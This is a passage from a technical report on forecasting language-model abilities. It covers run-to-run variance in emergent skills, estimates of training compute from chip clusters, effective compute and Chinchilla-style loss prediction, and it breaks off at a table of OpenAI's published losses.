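| B | 25% | 22% | 2% |
| C | 40% | 33% | 2% |
| D | 60% | 49% | 80% |

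The average rises gradually, but a developer who trains one model of each size never sees the average. The sequence in the last column has a 24% chance (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.6). Including the cases where the jump comes at B or C, the chance of a single clean jump from 2% to 80% is 46%. There is a 16% chance that all four models fail, and a 37% chance that some model does worse than a smaller one. The scores don't climb steadily like the average in any of these cases.

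Single runs can also start to succeed only at a size much larger than the task requires. In the addition experiments, some models succeeded once they had three layers, or two heads per layer, but most succeeded only at sizes well above that. Larger models are also not always more likely to succeed. On a counting task, as the models got wider, the share that succeeded fell for a while before recovering, although the successful runs kept getting better.

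Zhao and colleagues could not afford to pretrain large models hundreds of times, so they imitated doing so with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer of the half-billion-parameter version in 80 different ways, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some of the models scored close to 0% and the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reliably reached at least about 25% on the same mixture. The smaller models also split into two groups when measured by their loss on the questions, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. But a score near 0% on a four-option test means that a model is not answering in the required format, so the experiment mostly shows luck in relearning a format, which is much less interesting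 than luck in gaining knowledge or reasoning.

Some evidence also suggests that seeds matter little for most purposes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained most of the fifty Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues later used. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds, and only two of the fifty runs stood out. Yet models of the same size often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark average can therefore be stable while particular abilities vary from run to run.

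*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes repeated training runs for somewhat larger models. Its ten 7-billion-parameter models differ only in their seed, and each was trained on about 200 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, each run took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. Developers are unlikely to repeat a run that large just to measure the effect of chance, because it takes so much compute. All ten of the larger Pythia models solved the copying task, so chance probably matters most for abilities that a model can barely learn, which usually include newly emerging ones.

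### Many small skills behind a smooth curve

Sudden learning need not conflict with smooth scaling laws. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the skills are ranked from most to least used, they assume that the frequency of skill number k follows a power law:

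frequency of skill k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

The loss that a model could still remove comes from the skills it hasn't learned. Adding up the frequencies of all the skills after number n gives

removable loss ∝ 1 / n^α

A model learns each skill all at once, but there are so many skills that its total loss falls smoothly. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to model size, so the loss follows a power law in model size as well as in n.

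Michaud and colleagues measured α as about 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, a model ten times larger would have ten times as many skills, and its removable loss would be 17% lower. The last skill it learned would be about 12 times rarer than the smaller model's last skill (10^1.083 ≈ 12). If the smaller model had just learned a skill that is useful once in a million tokens, the larger one should be able to learn skills that are useful once in 12 million. It would also need about 12 times as much text, because the theory assumes that each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn.

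Before an ability appears, forecasters can measure how often it would help to predict the training text. This is hard in practice for an ability like finding flaws in software, which is probably many skills. A developer can also add relevant examples to the training text, which would make the skill more common, so the ability would appear sooner.

The theory works well on an artificial task designed to match its assumptions. Michaud and colleagues gave small networks 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues also tracked the loss on about 10 million individual tokens across Pythia models of up to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). On a few tokens, the loss dropped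 at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that predicting those tokens takes several skills, but acknowledge that learning may be gradual. The theory is hard to refute here because any smooth curve could be the sum of many small jumps.

They also tried to find the skills directly, by grouping tokens that affected the smallest model's parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result supports the theory only loosely. A later analysis, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), found that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. A forecaster who relied on the theory might expect some skills later than they arrive.

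The order in which skills appear may be more predictable than their timing. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models generally learned copying first, then tasks like changing letters to capitals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical orders. The orders were similar even for models trained on different data, but considerably less so when the researchers set the passing score as a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed value. A small model may therefore show which ability is likely to come next without showing when. The largest model studied had used just under a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP by the end of the tracked period, and the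 tasks were much simpler than the ones forecasters usually care about.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

Many useful tasks require a combination of skills, and there are far too many combinations for all of them to appear in a model's training text. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways that were not in its training text.

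Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, work out how fast this ability should grow. They imagine that every passage of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's removable loss reflects how often it misunderstands passages. Their argument for pairs of skills goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages. Since skills are spread randomly over passages, those errors cannot ruin its performance on most skills, whichever passages they fall on.
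2. A larger model with half the removable loss misunderstands 5%.
3. Join its passages at random into pairs. At most 10% of the joined passages contain an error.
4. Each joined passage draws on random pairs of skills, so the reasoning in step 1 now applies to pairs. The larger model is at least as good at most pairs of skills as the smaller one was at most single skills.

Under the assumed scaling law, halving the removable loss takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which is 100 times the compute by the 6ND formula. The next hundredfold increase in compute extends the same competence to sets of four skills, and another extends it to sets of eight. These are minimum gains, so a real model could combine skills with less compute.

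The argument is mathematical, and Arora and Goyal trained no models to test it. The assumption that skills occur together at random is especially doubtful, because the skills used in a legal contract, for example, tend to come as a group. Arora and Goyal expect most abilities to improve gradually, and call the process "slow emergence". An ability can still appear suddenly if a task needs four skills and the model has only three. Its score may then stay near zero until it learns the fourth, which could happen quickly if the model forms one of the attention patterns described earlier.

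Forecasters can check for this by testing the parts of a task separately. If a model can do every part but not the whole, the full ability may be close. Liu and colleagues found that models learned combined tasks no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases they learned the combination before one of its parts, and in 3 they learned it before both. So failing a test of one part is useful evidence, though far from proof, that a model is some way from doing the whole task.

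### Forecasting a threshold as a probability

If training runs fall into two groups, an expected score can be a misleading forecast. Model D in the example has an expected score of 49%, but no single run would score near that. A better forecast is a 60% chance of a score around 80% and a 40% chance of a score around 2%. The chance that the model will solve at least half of the tasks is therefore 60%.

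A forecaster can learn little about these chances from one small model. Model A fails with nine seeds out of ten, and a forecaster who saw one of those failures might conclude that the task is out of reach. Even ten failures in ten runs would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from model A, the forecaster would need to train it with 29 seeds. Giving one failed model more attempts would only measure how often that model succeeds, not how often training produces a model that can do the task. A forecaster who saw a small model succeed by luck might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the next larger run is certain to succeed.

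A forecaster with the budget for many small runs should extrapolate the share that succeed. For models A, B and C, the shares are 10%, 25% and 40%. Their log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are −2.20, −1.10 and −0.41. A straight line through these points gives 0.56 for model D, or a 64% chance of success, close to the true 60%. Extrapolating the three single-run scores would have given 2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the shares follow such a line up to the size of commercial models. For forecasts of a broad benchmark average instead of one new ability, van der Wal and colleagues' results suggest that a single small run at each size is usually enough.

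## Estimating how much compute a new cluster will put into training

To place a planned training run on a trend line, a forecaster needs to know its compute, which developers seldom announce in advance. They do announce hardware, usually as a number of chips or gigawatts of electrical power. Converting these figures into FLOP is simple arithmetic, and most of the error comes from uncertainty about how much of the hardware the run will use.

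### From chips to FLOP

The training compute of a run is

C = n × P × u × t

Here n is the number of accelerators, P the peak FLOP per second of each, u the utilisation and t the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and large clusters lose time to broken parts.

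Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs for 90 days, at 40% utilisation. The 40% is an assumption, and outsiders rarely learn the true figure. For the peak speed, NVIDIA lists 360 petaFLOP (360 × 10^15 FLOP) per second for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs working with 16-bit numbers, or 5 × 10^15 per GPU. But that figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip saves work by skipping numbers that are zero. Training normally uses dense arithmetic, which skips nothing and runs at half the speed. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives the dense figure as 2.5 × 10^15. Ninety days is 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, so

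C = 10^5 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Overlooking sparsity would double this result. It would also distort a comparison with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, because NVIDIA gives Rubin's training speeds as dense figures. Rubin's 288 petaFLOP per rack looks slower than Blackwell's sparse figure of 360, but Rubin is 1.6 times as fast when both are measured dense.

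Precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, matters even more. Chips do 8-bit arithmetic faster than 16-bit arithmetic, and the 6ND formula counts an operation as one FLOP at either precision. An 8-bit run can therefore train a larger model, or use more text, in the same time. Coarser rounding may make the model somewhat worse, so an 8-bit FLOP can improve it slightly less than a 16-bit FLOP. The table uses the same 90 days and 40% as before.

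| Chip and precision | Peak FLOP per second, per GPU | 100,000 GPUs | 400,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 5 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.2 × 10^27 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^27 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

Halving the precision doubles the speed on Blackwell, as it did on older chips, but multiplies it by more than four on Rubin. A forecaster who doesn't know which precision a developer will use on Rubin is therefore uncertain about the speed by a factor of more than four from this alone.

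Utilisation and duration have smaller effects. With 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at 16 bits, raising utilisation from 30% to 50% increases the total from 5.8 × 10^26 to 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a 60-day run gives 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a 120-day run gives 1.0 × 10^27. The research group Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks this trend could end around 2027. Very long runs are unattractive because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and may finish with a better model.

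If an announcement gives a cluster's size in gigawatts, that figure has to be converted to a number of GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the server power of a Blackwell GPU at about 1,830 watts and adds roughly 14% for other computing equipment. That comes to about 2,090 watts per GPU, so one gigawatt runs around 480,000 GPUs. If the announced figure also covers cooling and the rest of the building, the number falls by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, to between 280,000 and 435,000. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt Rubin site has 40,000 GPUs, or 400,000 per gigawatt.

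### What a new generation changes besides speed

Blackwell Ultra is a later version of Blackwell, and many of the clusters developers built in 2026 use it. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports that the chip has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic than the original Blackwell, but is no faster at 16 or 8 bits.

| Per GPU | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 4-bit FLOP per second | 10 × 10^15 | 15 × 10^15 | 35 × 10^15 |
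| Memory | 186 GB | 278 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| GPUs linked in one rack | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Memory and the connections between GPUs limit how large a model a developer can use in practice. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10 terabytes. The standard server of the generation before Blackwell linked eight GPUs with 0.64 terabytes in total, so such a model needed at least 16 servers, with much slower connections between servers than inside them. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 terabytes, but a Blackwell Ultra rack already has about 20, and Rubin links no more GPUs than Blackwell did. The large step in feasible model size came with Blackwell, so a forecast that also attributes it to Rubin would count it twice.

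Mixture-of-experts models gain the most from these racks. They send each token through only a few of their many blocks of parameters, so the N in the 6ND formula counts only the parameters each token uses. Memory limits the total number of parameters, and FLOP limit the number each token uses, so a developer with larger racks can make a model bigger without a matching rise in training compute.

Memory bandwidth matters mainly for RL. During RL training, a model spends much of its time writing attempts one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Rubin reads memory 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell. Going by these specifications, a developer with Rubin chips could run considerably more RL in the same time, even where the 16-bit arithmetic is only 1.6 times as fast.

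Specifications give only an upper limit, and the best public check on them is MLPerf Training, a set of tests that measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed standard. Rubin first appeared in version 6.1, in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of Blackwell Ultra GPUs took 8.03 minutes. Rubin's roughly twofold speedup on this test was its largest. On the other six tests, it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast per GPU, including 1.4 times on the new RL test. The RL test used a 397-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. That model fits easily on either system, so the test may understate how much Rubin's faster memory helps with larger models.

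These gains are much smaller than some of the peak figures suggest. A twofold gain would put Rubin's utilisation at 23% if Blackwell Ultra's was 40% and both systems ran DeepSeek-V3 mainly in 8-bit arithmetic, where Rubin's peak is 3.5 times as high. With 4-bit arithmetic, Rubin's utilisation would be about 34%. In either case, applying the old 40% to the new chip's peak speed would overestimate the run's compute. Software usually improves after a chip ships, and NVIDIA reports faster reruns on three of the tests, though MLPerf had not verified them.

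NVIDIA also advertises that Rubin can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter of the GPUs that Blackwell needs. That figure is a projection for training a 10-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens in a month. It may be right for a model of that size, but nobody has measured it in a public test, so the measured factor of 1.4 to 2 over Blackwell Ultra is a better starting point for a forecast.

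The test is also much smaller and shorter than a real run. NVIDIA's speed scaled with over 97% efficiency from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs. Its largest entry in the round used 10,240 GPUs, but those were Blackwell Ultra. A run on 100,000 GPUs is about ten times larger than that and lasts months instead of minutes, which leaves far more room for failures and delays.

### The clusters behind the models of 2026

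Developers rarely say which machines trained which model, so outsiders mostly know the size of each developer's whole chip fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the size of five developers' fleets at the end of 2025, just before they trained many of the models they released in 2026. It gives sizes in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs needed to match a fleet's peak 8-bit speed.

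| Developer | Fleet at end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its power use rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to convert those figures into chip counts. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing came to 1.64 million chips, which is close to the power-based estimate. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

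The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because the main figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about a competitor. There is better information about Anthropic's largest site, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built as part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Those chips provide about as much compute as 470,000 H100s.

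Fleets have kept growing since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest single AI data centre in November 2026. Grok 4, from 2025, was the largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026, but at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP it was small relative to these fleets.

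### A cluster is not a run

Project Rainier shows how far off the simple calculation can be. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, half its 8-bit speed. If the Indiana campus had spent 90 days on one 16-bit run at 40% utilisation, it would have performed about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models stayed under 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of the models below that level set new records. A forecaster who assumed that the whole campus would work on one run would have overestimated the compute for most of Anthropic's models by a factor of at least 14.

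Experienced observers made a smaller version of the same mistake. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed compute estimates and commented under backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 8 bits. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used half as much hardware and 16-bit arithmetic, which together cut the estimate to a quarter. Epoch AI had estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, but called the figure speculative and gave a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

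The exceptions to Anthropic's statement are probably the largest models, which matter most here because they are the most likely to show a new ability. Nesov thinks they may include Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. Anthropic also gave only an upper limit. It said that many models used considerably less, but not how much less each one used.

Any such total may leave out some of the compute a developer used. Anthropic's figure covers post-training, but developers also spend compute on generating artificial training text and on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that counts of training compute often omit both. If a developer distils a 10^26 FLOP model from one that took 10^27, the smaller total is correct but omits most of the compute needed to make the model.

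The rest of a cluster's time goes to other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving its users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Developers want to be sure that their algorithms are right before they commit to an expensive run, as the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. RL also takes a share of the final run, so it is no longer safe to assume that pretraining makes up 90–99% of training compute, as it once did.

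For example, the 400,000 Blackwell GPUs in the first table can perform 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits. If half of that serves users and three-quarters of the remainder goes to experiments, the final training run gets an eighth of the total, or 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If RL takes 30% of the run, pretraining gets 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a tenth of the total. Predictions of pretraining loss should use the pretraining figure.

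These shares describe a whole company, though, and a developer can also reserve one new cluster for one run, so the estimate for a particular cluster has a wide range. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs might put 8 × 10^25 FLOP into the final run if a tenth of its computing over 90 days goes to that run at 16 bits, or 1.6 × 10^27 if the whole cluster works on it at 8 bits. The forecaster can narrow this twentyfold range with anything the developer has said about the cluster's purpose, and with the share of its hardware that its earlier runs used. Anthropic has begun to help by reporting its allocation of compute, one of three measures of the company in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

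The trend in the size of past training runs is a useful check, because it reflects how developers have used their hardware. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. But developers sometimes depart from the trend. Each new GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the last, and continuing that pattern would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. Transformer reports that OpenAI instead pretrained it with less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had far more hardware by then, so a lack of chips does not explain the choice.

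### Effective compute

Equal amounts of training compute can produce very different models, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data. Effective compute accounts for this. It is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

In Nesov's example, if Anthropic needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, and methods from later in 2026 are three times as efficient, then a new model of the same quality needs only 10^26 FLOP. The two runs have the same effective compute.

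Effective compute is the right measure for comparing a planned run with models that a developer trained under an older recipe. Using it to extend a scaling law that the developer fitted to small models under the new recipe would count the efficiency gain twice, because those models already benefit from the better methods.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency improves. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the standard estimate as about 3× a year, based on work by Ho and colleagues covering pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, puts many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates about 6×. MIRI's own analysis measures how quickly the smallest training compute used to reach each level of ability fell among models from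 2023 to 2025. The median is 16× a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement is 60×.

Compounding turns these into very different forecasts. The last column shows the gain over 18 months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Gain over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first estimate | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 5× |
| Ho and colleagues, later estimate | Scores on many benchmarks | 6× | 15× |
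| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 64× |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 465× |

If a run uses eight times the training compute of one 18 months earlier, its effective compute is about 40 times larger by the first estimate and about 3,700 times larger by the last. These estimates differ by a factor of about 90, which is far more than any plausible error in the number of GPUs.

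The estimates differ partly because the higher figures count post-training, which developers improved rapidly in those years, and the 3× figure does not. They differ more because MIRI's figures measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, rather than how fast the leader advances. Followers can copy published methods, train on the leader's outputs and aim at known benchmarks, which the leader could not do. A forecaster can use a catch-up rate to estimate how soon smaller developers will have today's abilities, but can infer much less from it about what the leader's next run will be able to do. For that question, the range from 3× to 6× is a better starting point. MIRI's analyst expects catch-up progress of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

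Efficiency gains can also depend on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might be only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 FLOP, but 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A developer who measured the gain on small models and applied that figure to a large run would then underestimate the gain.

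### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, investigated where the gains in pretraining come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model design and training method, starting with GPT-2's, and a public training dataset. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 design on 2025 data. They could not compare the models by loss because the training data differed, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They repeated runs with several seeds to reduce noise.

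With 10^19 FLOP of training, six years of improvements in data were equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in models to 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer who adopted both would gain roughly their product, about 44×. That is 1.9× a year, clearly below the lowest estimate above. The experiment used public recipes, left out post-training, and would show little of the benefit from methods that help only at large scale.

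Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting models into memory, a benefit that an experiment at a small fixed size cannot measure. They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, because poor text takes up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb almost everything. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model if it leaves so little text that the same pages have to be repeated dozens of times in training. A run of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP is almost 80 million times larger than theirs, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may be quite different at that scale.

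Even so, the result is relevant to emergent abilities in a way that a single efficiency figure is not. A more efficient algorithm probably helps with most kinds of text, whereas a developer can choose data to improve one particular ability. Two runs with the same effective compute could therefore differ in the very ability being forecast, and developers usually keep their choice of text secret.

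## Predicting a model's loss from its training compute

Once a forecaster has estimated a run's compute, a scaling law converts it into a predicted loss. This is probably the most reliable step in the forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs thousands of times smaller, and even a large error in the compute estimate changes the predicted loss only slightly. Predicting which abilities a model will have at a given loss is much harder, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 help only a little.

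### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with N and D defined as in the 6ND formula. E is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have with unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

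Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. It used a similar amount of compute, but its developers made the model too large for that compute and trained it on too little text.

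If a developer has ten times Chinchilla's compute, it can multiply both parameters and tokens by √10, or about 3.16, since compute is 6ND. That gives 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens and a loss of 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86. The total loss falls by 4%, but the part above E, the only part that training can reduce, falls by 29%.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from a graph in the Chinchilla paper and found that the formula fitted it poorly. One of the Chinchilla researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

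| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 times the compute | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The original and corrected constants give nearly the same loss at Chinchilla's size, but the gap more than doubles over the next thousandfold increase in compute. Under the corrected constants, a developer needs about 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute to reach the loss that the original constants give for 10 times. Both sets of constants came from the same experiments, so a curve can appear to fit the available data and still be far off at the larger amounts of compute that a forecaster needs to predict.

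Errors in the compute estimate have less effect on the predicted loss. A final run on the previous section's cluster of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs might use anywhere from 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.883 at the bottom of that twentyfold range and 1.856 at the top. However, the removable part of the loss is still about 40% smaller at the top, and small differences in average loss can accompany large differences in ability.

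### Fitting the curve on small runs

Chinchilla's constants apply only to DeepMind's text, tokenizer and methods of 2022, so they are unsuitable for predicting the loss of a new commercial model. A developer planning a large run instead trains a series of small models with its chosen recipe, measures their losses on the same unseen text, fits a curve to the results, and extends it to the size of the planned run.

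For example, suppose three small runs of 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP reach losses of 2.60, 2.40 and 2.24. The loss falls by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so each fall is 0.8 times the one before. If that ratio holds, the next four falls are 0.128, 0.102, 0.082 and 0.066, and a run of 10^26 FLOP will reach a loss of 1.86. If it holds indefinitely, all the falls after 10^22 FLOP add up to 0.64, which puts E at 1.60.

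This method is very sensitive to noise. If the largest of the three runs had reached a loss of 2.25 instead of 2.24, each fall would be 0.75 times the one before, E would be 1.80, and the predicted loss at 10^26 FLOP would be 1.94. An error of 0.01 in one small run would therefore change the forecast by 0.08, about as much as a tenfold change in compute would at that scale. Developers can reduce the problem by doing many small runs and making the largest of them as large as they can afford.

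OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from its training compute, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The researchers fitted a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c plays the role of E, to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at its early results, and measured loss on internal code that was not in the training text. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

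OpenAI made this forecast before the result was known, which makes it better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But it is only one success, and OpenAI chose to publish it. Other developers may have made predictions that failed without publishing them. OpenAI also reported compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

At Anthropic, a team called Science of Scaling does this kind of work. In an interview reported in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the team's head, Ted Moskovitz, stressed how hard it is to run a controlled experiment when so many things change at once. The team's useful results go to the people who decide on large training runs, to reduce their uncertainty when they commit the compute.

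### What breaks the fit

The formula assumes that all D tokens are new text, and a developer may not have enough. Suppose a developer had 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute but only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, and spent all the extra compute on a larger model. By the corrected constants, the loss would be 1.90, instead of 1.86 with enough new text, and no model of any size could get below 1.89 on those tokens. The developer can repeat the text, but a model learns less from a repeated page than from a new one, and a curve fitted to small runs without repeated text will not reflect this.

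Many developers also depart from Chinchilla's ratio on purpose. Patel and Han write that the leading models train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's ratio, because smaller models are cheaper to run, both during RL and for users. At 10^26 FLOP, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.88 for a model with Chinchilla's ratio and 1.90 for one with 100 times as many tokens per parameter. A model with Chinchilla's ratio would reach a loss of 1.90 with about a sixth of the compute, so a forecaster who knows the compute but assumes the wrong ratio can be as far off as one who gets the compute wrong by a factor of six. The formula is also less reliable at such high ratios, because its developers had little data there.

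The *constants* in the curve describe only one way of training. If the developer adopts a new model design after fitting the curve, the small runs no longer represent the large one. Changes to the training text can be especially misleading. For example, a developer that adds more code will probably see its loss on code fall faster than the old curve predicts, even if the model is no better at predicting anything else. The developer can correct for such changes by repeating the small runs with them, but those runs still will not show the benefit of methods that help only at large scale.

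Large runs can also go wrong in ways that small ones don't. Training adjusts each parameter using a gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the change. Patel and Han note that gradients can become extremely large or shrink to almost nothing as models, clusters and training times grow. A fitted curve applies only to runs that go well. When training becomes unstable, the loss ends up above the curve, or the developer abandons the run and the forecast can't be tested. A forecaster should therefore allow a wider margin of error above the predicted loss than below it.

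### The losses OpenAI published

For years after GPT-4, the leading developers rarely published losses, until Pachocki released figures for OpenAI's models on 22 November 2026. Pachocki wrote that publishing them took some thought because competitors can see from them where OpenAI stands. The aim was to make loss a shared measure of progress that developers could use to set common limits on training.

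The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on a German technology site, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with different losses. For each loss L, the table adds e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token.

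| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
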